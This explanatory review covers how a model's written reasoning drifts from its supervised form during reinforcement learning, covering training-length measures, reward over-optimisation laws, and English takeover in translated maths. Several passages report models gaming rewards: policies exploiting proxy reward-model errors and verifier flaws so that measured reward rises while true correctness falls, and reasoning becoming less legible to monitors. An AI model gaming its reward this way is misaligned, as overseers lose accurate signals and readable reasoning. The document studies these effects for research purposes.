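# How reasoning-structure drift scales with reinforcement learning duration and compute

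## Supervised reasoning form and the three ways to measure how far training has gone

Reasoning-structure drift occurs when a language model, during reinforcement learning, departs from the form of written reasoning it learned earlier from examples. Many developers train reasoning models in two stages. In the first, the model imitates worked responses and learns their language, layout and order of steps. In the second, it writes its own responses to problems with checkable answers, and training makes responses with correct final answers more likely. People who read the reasoning, whether to follow an argument or to catch the model misbehaving, depend on the form learned in the first stage, but the second stage mostly doesn't reward keeping it. Drift rates are hard to compare across studies, partly because researchers measure training in three different ways.

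Asked how old the architect of the Sydney Opera House was when the building opened, a model that has learned to plan first would list three sub-questions: who designed it, what year that person was born, and what year the building opened. It would then write one step for each, finding Jørn Utzon, 1918 and 1973, and answer 55. In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on a form of this kind, in which each step holds a thought, a search query, the retrieved documents and a short summary to carry forward.

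An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so any response that ends in 55 gets full marks, even if the model skips the second sub-question, pastes the plan into every step as filler, or switches into Danish halfway through.

### What each stage of training scores

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It raises the probability the model assigns to each word of an example response, so it teaches the wording of the plan as well as the answer. The result is the supervised reasoning form, meaning the language, layout, order of steps, and links between plan and steps that the model learned from the examples. Any later departure from this form counts as drift, even if it is harmless or helpful.

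The second stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples responses, called rollouts. A program extracts the final answer from each and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The program does not check the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text before the answer.

Most of the studies use an algorithm called GRPO to turn these scores into updates. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, sets it out, the algorithm samples a group of rollouts for one question and computes an advantage for each:

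Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25, each correct rollout gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two and found little difference in performance.

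Every word in a rollout receives the same advantage, which matters for drift. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* that good local choices therefore lose probability when a later mistake makes the answer wrong, and bad ones gain probability when the model recovers. For example, a careful plan becomes less likely if an arithmetic slip later in the rollout leads to a wrong answer.

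Few real training runs use a pure outcome reward. DeepSeek added a format reward for enclosing the reasoning in the right tags, weighted equally with its accuracy reward. Qian and colleagues added rewards for format and for following the plan, but applied them only when the answer scored zero. Rewards like these protect only some parts of the reasoning's form from drift.

### Surface, structure and reliance

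Three layers of the form can drift independently. The first is the surface, meaning the language, tags and headings, which a simple program can check. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had no SFT stage, sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance.

Structure, meaning the order of the steps and whether they carry out the plan, is harder to measure. Qian and colleagues score the word overlap (F1, from 0 to 1) between each planned sub-question and the thought that should address it, then average over the steps. A thought that repeats its sub-question word for word scores 1, so the measure can rise while the planning becomes a formality. They therefore gave full reward to any score above 0.25, which removes the incentive to copy.

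The choice of method is another proxy for structure. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from a 14-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and had a language model group them by solution strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the later responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier responses to the same question, though some of those strategies may have been rare rather than new, given the small sample. The experiment began from a base model that had not been taught a reasoning form, so it shows that reinforcement learning can restructure reasoning but provides little evidence about how well SFT prevents such changes.

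Reliance is whether the answer depends on the written steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures it in two ways. Causal importance is how much the reasoning affects the model's answer, and sufficiency is whether a separate verifier can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Across 40 tasks, training with outcome rewards did not reliably improve either measure.

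A study that finds no drift in one layer (surface, structure or reliance) has not ruled out drift in the other two. A model can keep its tags and its plan but reach the answer by some other route, so surface and structure appear intact even though the model no longer relies on its written reasoning. It can also switch languages, which changes the surface, and still use every step.

### Steps

The most common measure of training is the number of steps, where a step is one round of sampling rollouts and updating the model. It is also the least comparable across runs, because the number of rollouts per step varies. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) uses 4 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, so a run of 300 steps contains 9,600 rollouts. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses 256 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, so a run passes 9,600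 rollouts in its third step.

| Study | Prompts × rollouts per step | Rollouts per step | Step at which the total reaches 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4 × 8 | 32 | 300th |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 32 × 16 | 512 | 19th |
| Khatri and colleagues (standard batch) | 48 × 16 | 768 | 13th |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 256 × 16 | 4,096 | 3rd |
| Cheng and colleagues | 512 × 16 | 8,192 | 2nd |

Converting all training lengths to rollouts does not make them fully comparable. DeepSeek uses "step" for a single update of the model, and samples 8,192 rollouts at a time for 16 such updates. NVIDIA's team made four updates per round of sampling. The learning rate, which scales each update, was three times as high at DeepSeek as in the runs of Feng and colleagues. Rollouts are also not all equivalent. *BroRL* (2025) treats the number of rollouts per prompt as a scaling dimension separate from the number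 of steps. A finding such as "drift appeared after 90 steps" therefore applies to one training recipe, and a reader needs the batch size before comparing it with other results.

### Distance from the starting policy

A second approach ignores how long training took and asks how far the model has moved. The model as it stands when reinforcement learning begins is the starting policy, π₀. The usual measure of distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

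KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)], over responses y that the current model π writes to prompt x

If a model can begin a response only with a plan or without one, the starting policy might choose each half the time, and the trained policy might choose one of them 90% of the time. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting one is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In the opposite direction, it is about 0.51 nats. This asymmetry is one reason Lambert warns, in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, that KL is a "distance" only in a loose sense.

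In this example, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats whether the model nearly always plans or nearly always skips the plan. In full responses, the terms also add up over words, so a thousand small changes of phrasing can raise the divergence as much as losing the whole plan. KL divergence therefore measures how much the distribution of text has moved, but not which layer moved.

Entropy often appears on the same charts, but it measures how spread out the model's choices are. In the example it falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats. If the model then reversed its preference, from 90/10 to 10/90, entropy would not change, but the divergence between those two policies would be about 1.76 nats.

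Researchers estimate the KL divergence of a real language model from samples, because there are too many possible responses to compute it exactly. The simplest estimator, K1, averages the log ratio over the sampled responses. In the two-option case, a single sample gives either 0.59 or −1.61, and the average over many samples comes to 0.37. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that this estimator is very noisy and can come out negative, though the true divergence is never negative. A common alternative, K3, computes r − 1 − ln r, where r is the starting policy's probability divided by the current one. It gives 0.14 or 2.39 in the same case, never goes below zero, and has the same average as K1.

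The choice of estimator matters more when the estimate is used in training, as a KL penalty on moving away from a reference policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports experiments on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with each estimator placed either in the reward or directly in the loss. K1 in the reward trained stably and gave the best results, while K3 in the reward led to collapse. The gradient of K1 in the loss averages to zero, so it adds noise without pulling the model toward the reference. The same penalty coefficient in two papers can therefore constrain their models to quite different degrees.

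The reference policy can also change during training. DeepSeek replaced it with the latest model every 400 steps, so after the first replacement the logged KL measured distance from a recent snapshot rather than from the starting policy. Many recent recipes drop the KL penalty, though a team can still log the divergence. Lambert shows one such run, of about a million rollouts on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which the reward kept climbing but KL rose and then fluctuated, so distance did not increase steadily with the number of steps.

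### Compute

The third measure is the total computation, usually in GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues use it to predict how reward grows, with the curve

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is compute, R₀ the reward at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the point at which half the gain has arrived, and B the steepness. Fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve closely predicted the second half. It describes the pass rate on held-out problems, however, and a predictable pass rate does not imply that the form of the reasoning changes predictably too.

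Within one run, compute rises with every step, but not in strict proportion, because longer rollouts take more computation to generate. Across recipes, runs with similar step counts can use very different amounts of compute. The 100,000 GPU-hour run by Khatri and colleagues took 7,400 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model, while a run on a larger model of a different design took 7,100 steps on about half the compute. Hardware and engineering also affect how much training a GPU-hour delivers. For example, a pipeline that leaves processors idle for less time fits more training into each GPU-hour without changing what the model learns from each rollout.

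### Four shapes of drift

Whichever scale goes on the horizontal axis, the evidence contains four kinds of curve.

Steady growth means that each stretch of training adds about as much change as the one before. Wang and colleagues found something close to this in the log-probabilities of individual words, which they tracked across successive checkpoints on a fixed set of reasoning traces from the base model. In all 13 of their settings, straight lines fitted most of these series well (R² above 0.7), with "wait" and "but" rising and "earlier" and "alternatively" falling. The weights changed almost as regularly. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that the dominant component of the weight change grows linearly, and that this component alone recovers over 99% of the gain in performance.

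In other cases, the change happens early and then levels off. NVIDIA's team saw entropy drop sharply near the start of training and stay low unless they intervened. Comparing only two late checkpoints from such a run would miss the drop.

A sudden switch is the most striking pattern and the easiest to misread. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero abruptly began to use "wait" more often when reflecting. Its responses also became much longer at step 8,200, but clearly because DeepSeek had just doubled the maximum length.

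In the last pattern, repeated runs change in different directions. Feng and colleagues repeated a run 20 times, and by the end the model admitted its failures more often than at the start in ten runs and less often in the other ten. Averaging the runs would hide most of that movement, and a single run would look like evidence of a trend that does not exist.

A steady change in a language model's scores can produce a sudden switch in its output. The model computes a score for each candidate word, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two candidates, the probability of the second is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is its lead in score. If g starts at −6 and grows by 0.05 per training step, the probability rises from 0.2% to about 5% by step 60 and 95% by step 180. If the model always writes the more likely word, its output switches once, at step 120, even though g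 grows at a constant rate.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) found an example of this in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models on ten sentences in which the right word has a close rival, such as "shame" and "guilt", and saw abrupt jumps in a score for the model's preference between the two. The jumps persisted when they froze the vectors that represent the words, so a sudden rearrangement of those vectors could not be the cause. They traced the discontinuity to the softmax. The experiment was a small supervised one on single words, with no reinforcement learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of models, also makes the broader point that changes in behaviour and changes inside the model need not come at the same time or be equally abrupt.

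How often researchers evaluate a model also affects which changes they can see. Khatri and colleagues evaluated their models every 100 steps, which is often enough to track a slow reward curve, but a change in reasoning form that took 30 steps would look instantaneous at that interval.

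## Reward over-optimisation as a function of distance from the starting policy

The best-measured curves of response quality against KL divergence predate today's reasoning models. They come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model, trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, scores the policy's responses. The reward model is only a proxy for people's judgement, and a policy trained against it for long enough produces responses that score well without being good. Researchers call this over-optimisation, meaning training past the point where a higher measured reward still indicates better true quality. Because the curves track the quality of whole responses, they bear on reasoning-structure drift only through an analogy that is weaker than it appears.

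### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its responses with both models. Each policy started as a GPT-3 model that had undergone SFT on human-written demonstrations, so, like many reasoning models, it had already been taught a way of responding before optimisation began.

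They optimised in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and only the one the proxy scores highest is kept. This leaves the weights unchanged but produces a new distribution over responses, whose KL divergence from the original is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, without a KL penalty in most runs.

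### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two short formulas describe the gold reward R, counted from zero at the starting policy:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how much true quality the policy gains as it moves away, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n law is a parabola in d that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL is four times its value at the peak.

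For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d. The gold reward peaks where this slope reaches zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its value there is β times d. The reward returns to its starting value when ln d = α/β, where d is e (about 2.72) times its value at the peak. Since KL is the square of d, KL is then about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are round numbers for illustration and not fitted values, the peak lies near 20 nats and the return to zero near 148:

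| KL from the starting policy (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.9 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

More than half of the gain occurs within the first nat of KL, although Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds close to the origin, where its slope is infinite. After the peak, the gain declines smoothly, with no threshold. Doubling the KL from its value at the peak reduces the gain by less than a tenth, whatever the values of α and β. The proxy score keeps rising during this decline, so a team that tracks only the proxy won't notice it.

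The position of the peak depends exponentially on the ratio of the two constants. With α still at 1, raising β from 0.4 to 0.5 brings the peak forward to about 7 nats, and lowering β to 0.3 pushes the peak out to about 106 nats. A team therefore could not rely on constants from another team's run to decide when to stop training.

The law can also be expressed in training steps, at least for this recipe. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Gold reward that peaked at step 1,000 would then return to its starting value at about step 2,700. This relationship between KL and steps does not hold in some other recipes, as in the run Lambert shows.

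The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where it held. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after trying several alternatives on the data they already had, and checked it by fitting the low-KL part of each curve and extrapolating to the rest.

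### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models delay the decline. In the reinforcement-learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size and explain the differences with β alone, which fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More training data for the proxy also helped, though less regularly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

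Policy size had less effect, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from training, but both peaked at nearly the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

More surprisingly, adding a KL penalty gave the policy a higher proxy score at a given KL but did not improve its gold score. The penalised runs followed the same gold-reward curve and stopped sooner, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds, a penalty on the whole response limits how far the policy moves from its starting point without improving the gold score at a given distance, though a team could also penalise the reasoning text and the actions separately.

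They also caution against using KL to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect. A policy can move far in directions that affect neither reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. Even within one method, the same KL can accompany different outcomes. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes entropy-bonus experiments in which KL values that accompanied severe over-optimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model did not lead to immediate collapse in models of 1 and 6.9 billion.

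The rise and fall also appears in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on summarising Reddit posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. Win rates, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure, rose and then fell as KL grew, and loosely constrained runs often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

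The logarithmic law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls with d more than this particular formula. Policy size mattered more than Gao and colleagues had found. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, hardly over-optimised at all.

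Rafailov and colleagues also calculated how much of the change in a response's log-probability its length alone could explain. The share was larger in smaller models and, at every model size, under a tighter KL budget. A simple surface feature can therefore account for much of a policy's change while its total distance from the starting policy is still small.

A more accurate proxy does not necessarily move the peak in gold reward further out. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies against language models acting as judges, with a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set than judges that answered directly. But in one matched pair of 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained against the reasoning judge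 peaked at a gold rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained against the direct judge peaked at 961. The two judges had also been trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The curves are measured over training steps, and the ratings are relative scores like those used in chess.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the supply of preference data

In both laws, a policy close to its starting point has changed only a little in quality. Its proxy reward, however, can be much higher. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not exponentially rare, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost zero KL and are no better than the starting policy.

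A policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the starting policy by making very rare, very large reward errors slightly more common. Suppose that, for any large t, one response in t³ has an error above t. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats from the starting policy. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, producing errors above 10,000 that often would require a divergence of about 50,000 nats.

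If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, then under the theory true quality can instead rise without limit as the KL penalty loosens. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled looked light-tailed, so the theory leaves the decline in the gold reward unexplained. The researchers suggest that errors and quality are not independent, so that the responses with the most inflated scores also tend to be bad. A verifier that gives 0 or 1 avoids the heavy-tailed failure because no response can score above 1.

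In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, reworked the laws to include the amount of preference data. Their upper bound on the gain in true quality is

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons behind the proxy, σ the spread of true quality among responses, and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the possible gain grows with the square root of KL, much as in the early part of the older curves. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), the data cannot support any further gain, and extra distance brings only risk. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

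Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of this bound with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward followed √(ln M) closely, with R² between about 0.95 and 0.99. A plain ln M fit nearly as well (for the smallest proxy without label noise, its R² was 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root), so the square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. They selected and reweighted responses sampled from a fixed model and left policy training to future work, so the new law is still untested on the kind of run in which drift occurs.

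### Applying the laws to reasoning form

The gold reward first rises because it often agrees with the proxy reward, then falls because the policy exploits the cases where they disagree. There is no reason to expect the same rise and fall in fidelity to a taught reasoning form. A policy straight from SFT already writes in that form most of the time, so fidelity has little room to rise. An outcome reward also does not score the form, whereas a faulty reward model would mis-score it, so the policy is not directly rewarded for bad form.

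Optimisation pressure can still change the form of responses indirectly, through the correlation between form and correct answers. Suppose a policy plans in half of its responses to a question, and is right 30% of the time with a plan and 20% without. The closest policy in KL divergence that always answers correctly keeps the correct responses in their existing proportions and drops the rest. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is ln(1/0.25), or about 1.4 nats, and the share of responses with a plan rises from 50% to 60%. If the two accuracies were swapped, the share would fall to 40%.

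In either case, the pressure ends once all of a question's rollouts are correct, because GRPO then gets no learning signal from that question. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that outcome-only rewards saturated within a few steps in its experiments, leaving little signal for further training. A learned reward model can nearly always score some other response slightly higher, so its pressure need not end this way.

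When verifiers make mistakes, something closer to over-optimisation returns. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive conditions under which the verifier's reward rises while correctness falls, and show that the data available during training are in general not enough to detect the errors a verifier accepts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* demonstrates the effect in a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact verifier scored every rollout. In every replication run, training against one particular degraded verifier led to a lower true reward than in a control trained on the exact reward. Both papers concern the accuracy of the reward, but even a perfect verifier of answers would not protect the form of the reasoning.

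The case for expecting large drift is that the reasoning text can change freely without affecting the reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, and prove for this reason that it has a finite upper bound under SFT but none under RLVR. As they acknowledge, the theorem shows that unlimited drift is possible, not that it is typical. Their measure also grows without limit as the model's probability of producing any phrasing that people sometimes use approaches zero, so a model that always wrote the same clear English solution would count as having drifted enormously. The same property weakens their theorem that any limit on drift also limits reward, because a perfect score requires the model to rule out every answer but one, and that alone makes the measure infinite.

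Sullivan and Koller's experiments are more informative about practice. They trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, with five SFT runs and five RLVR runs for each. They used legibility as a proxy for drift, measuring how well other models could guess the answer the reasoning was leading to from part of that reasoning, without seeing the question. RLVR reasoning was less legible than SFT reasoning for Llama and Gemma, where the task demanded new behaviour, but not for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and got about two-thirds of its improvement from learning to stop after answering. However, they did not plot legibility against KL from the starting policy, and their RLVR runs began from base models that had not been separately taught a form of reasoning.

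There is evidence that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting policy as it learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a binary reward and no KL penalty, and compared it with SFT on the same prompts. They then measured how much performance fell on unrelated benchmarks, including one for following instructions. Under both methods, the decline followed a single curve when plotted against KL from the starting policy, measured on the new task. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variance in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The reinforcement-learning runs moved much less in KL than the SFT runs, and their performance on the unrelated benchmarks barely fell.

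This is the closest result to a fitted law for something the reward ignores, and it gives some reason to expect drift to grow smoothly with distance. It does not settle whether reasoning form behaves the same way, because the benchmarks tested abilities on other prompts, whereas training directly changes the responses that contain the reasoning, which leaves its form more exposed. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured KL in the opposite direction, averaging over the starting policy's responses, so their values cannot be compared directly with those in the over-optimisation laws. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models further in KL from their instruction-tuned counterparts often had larger losses in safety, privacy and similar qualities, but it scored only the final outputs, not the reasoning.

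The KL distance from the starting policy sets a loose mathematical limit on drift. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to bound how much performance on an earlier task can fall. The same inequality limits the change in the average of any form score between 0 and 1 to √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats the average can change by at most 0.1, but at 2 nats the limit reaches 1, which allows any change. A policy that keeps to the taught form in 99% of its responses could drop to 1% at a distance of only 4.5 nats. In the worked example above, where the gold reward peaks near 20 nats, the form could therefore vanish while the gold reward was still rising.

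No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted a curve of fidelity to a taught reasoning form against KL divergence from the starting policy, though a few come near it. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) follows a model that learned by example to reason about images and then trained for 500 steps on a reward for drawing a box in the right place. The share of cases where the model drew the box correctly but named the wrong object rose from 4.01% to 4.98%. The increase is statistically clear over 10,000 test samples, but measurements taken only before and after training can't show the shape of the curve between them.

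*Where to Look* (2026) instead varies the KL penalty, in a model trained to reason its way to a target viewpoint. Success fell from 24.8% after SFT to 15.0% with a penalty coefficient of 0.05, and to 9.4% with a weaker penalty of 0.01. The model's decisions about when to stop worsened in the same order. These three points fit the idea that a model does worse when it is freer to move away from its starting policy, but they measure performance rather than reasoning structure, and they compare penalty strengths rather than distances from that policy.

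Other results suggest that form and reward can respond separately to distance from the starting policy. In the translation experiments of *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), a KL penalty kept responses shorter without limiting gains in quality. Most of those gains came before step 400, before most of the growth in length in the runs without a penalty. Changes in form are also not necessarily harmful. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that checkpoints with lower entropy were often easier to monitor, with a correlation of about −0.82 between entropy and monitorability in one medical test, though entropy does not measure distance from the starting policy.

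A single curve for form against KL might not exist, even for one recipe. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, Llama and Gemma had more difficulty reading each other's output after separate RLVR runs than after the corresponding SFT runs, which suggests that each had drifted in its own direction. Feng and colleagues' repeated runs also moved in opposite directions. When runs diverge like this, KL could at best predict the likely size of a change in form, not its direction.

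## Reasoning language in translated mathematics

Language is the easiest part of the supervised reasoning form to track during training, because a program can count the words of each language in every rollout. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-lingual Collapse* while training small models on mathematics problems in Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. Some of the models switched from reasoning in the problem's language to reasoning in English, in one case within about 150 training steps. Park and colleagues call this cross-lingual collapse. Although this drift is in the surface layer, it matters a good deal to readers who don't know English.

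### The Ukrainian run

Park and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a set of school word problems in English, and filtered the translations with an automatic quality score. They trained with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers, and did not first fine-tune the models on reasoning in the target language. Most of the starting models were instruction-tuned and already answered mostly in the language of the question. Here, that habit takes the place of a form of reasoning taught by supervised fine-tuning.

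The target word ratio is the share of words in a response that belong to the language of the problem, after a program has removed the mathematical notation. The program sorts words by script, so it would miss a switch from Ukrainian to Russian. A ratio of 50% could mean either that half the rollouts are in English or that every rollout is half in English. Some responses put English headings over Korean sentences, which lowers the ratio even though the reasoning is still in Korean.

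The clearest collapse into English came in the Ukrainian run of Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta. English replaced most of the Ukrainian in its rollouts between about steps 100 and 250, and by the end only 0.3% of the words were Ukrainian. Accuracy on Ukrainian problems rose sharply during the switch and finished at 70.9%, 17 percentage points above its starting level.

Accuracy on the English versions of the problems rose by only 0.6 points, to 80.8%. The model seems to have gained mainly by applying a skill it already had in English to Ukrainian questions. A result from OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, supports this reading. Before training on Chinese problems, it solved 36% of the test problems in English but not in Chinese. After training, that share fell to 10%.

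The other runs show how much the outcome depends on the starting policy:

| Starting policy | Language of problems | Change in accuracy (points) | Target word ratio after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | +7.4 | 94.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Korean | +14.5 | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | +17.1 | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Chinese | +1.3 | 92.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | +4.9 | 99.3% |
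| OLMo-2-1B | Chinese | +34.3 | 0.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Chinese | +33.6 | 0.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Korean | +58.3 | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | +7.9 | 92.4% |

Park and colleagues attribute the severity of the drift to the amount of text in each language used in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. The three Llama-3.2-3B runs fit that explanation, but the rest of the table fits it less well. Qwen continued to reason in Ukrainian, while both OLMo models stopped reasoning in Chinese, even though Chinese is not a scarce language. Model size doesn't fully explain the results either, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo collapsed as completely as the smaller one.

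Other experiments confirm that models can also stop reasoning in widely used languages. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base with GRPO on mathematics in a single language. The share of responses in the test's language fell from 94.5% to 0.0% on a German test after training on German problems, and from 91.4% to 0.0% on a Chinese test after training on Chinese problems. A weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) did not prevent this. After SFT on the same languages, consistency was about 99%.

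When Huang and colleagues trained the model on English problems instead, it still reasoned in Chinese on 89% of the Chinese test and in German on 96% of the German test. Training on English problems was therefore not enough to displace the other languages. The drift appeared when the model was trained on problems in another language and could receive the reward by answering in English.

### Harder problems and the Korean run

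The number of training steps alone did not determine whether the model kept its language in Park and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Korean GSM8K for 2,000 steps, and it wrote 94% of its words in Korean at both the halfway point and the end. In a separate run that also included harder problems from the SimpleRL-Zoo collection, the Korean share on the GSM8K test was 14.5% after 2,000 steps.

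In the mixed run, the drift appeared first on hard problems. At step 1,000, the Korean share had fallen to 69% on MATH500, a test of more difficult mathematics, but was still 89% on GSM8K. By step 2,000, it was 2.1% on MATH500 and had fallen on GSM8K too. SFT on the same mixture, with solutions translated into Korean, left the Korean share at 96.8%, so the harder material alone did not cause the drift.

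Difficulty may have mattered because reasoning in English helped more on hard problems. At step 2,000, the model that now reasoned mostly in English scored 47.5% on Korean GSM8K, against 43.1% for the model that had kept to Korean. On MATH500, they scored 46.7% and 27.1%. English thus seems to have added only about 4 points on the easy problems and up to 20 on the hard ones. Part of the larger difference comes from practice on harder problems, since adding them to SFT raised the MATH500 score by 7 points without changing the reasoning language.

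Qwen had less to gain from switching to English reasoning than its score on English questions suggests. It solved about 74% of GSM8K when the questions were in English, but only 47.5% when they were in Korean and it reasoned mostly in English. It may often have misunderstood the Korean questions, which reasoning in English could not fix. The gap was much smaller for Llama, which scored 70.9% on Ukrainian questions and 80.8% on English ones after its switch. Difficulty understanding the questions may also explain why Qwen kept reasoning in Ukrainian, though nobody has tested this.

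Reasoning on hard problems also contains more English for training to reinforce. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that reasoning models mix languages more as tasks get harder, while their final answers tend to stay in the language of the question. So a person who reads only the answers could miss the change.

### How English attempts take over

GRPO can favour English even though the reward doesn't depend on language. Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for a Ukrainian problem. Six are in Ukrainian, three of them correct, and two are in English, both correct. By the earlier advantage formula, each correct rollout gets about +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The English rollouts average +0.77 and the Ukrainian ones −0.26, so the update makes English more likely. The next batch contains more English attempts, which produce more correct answers for the algorithm to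 reinforce.

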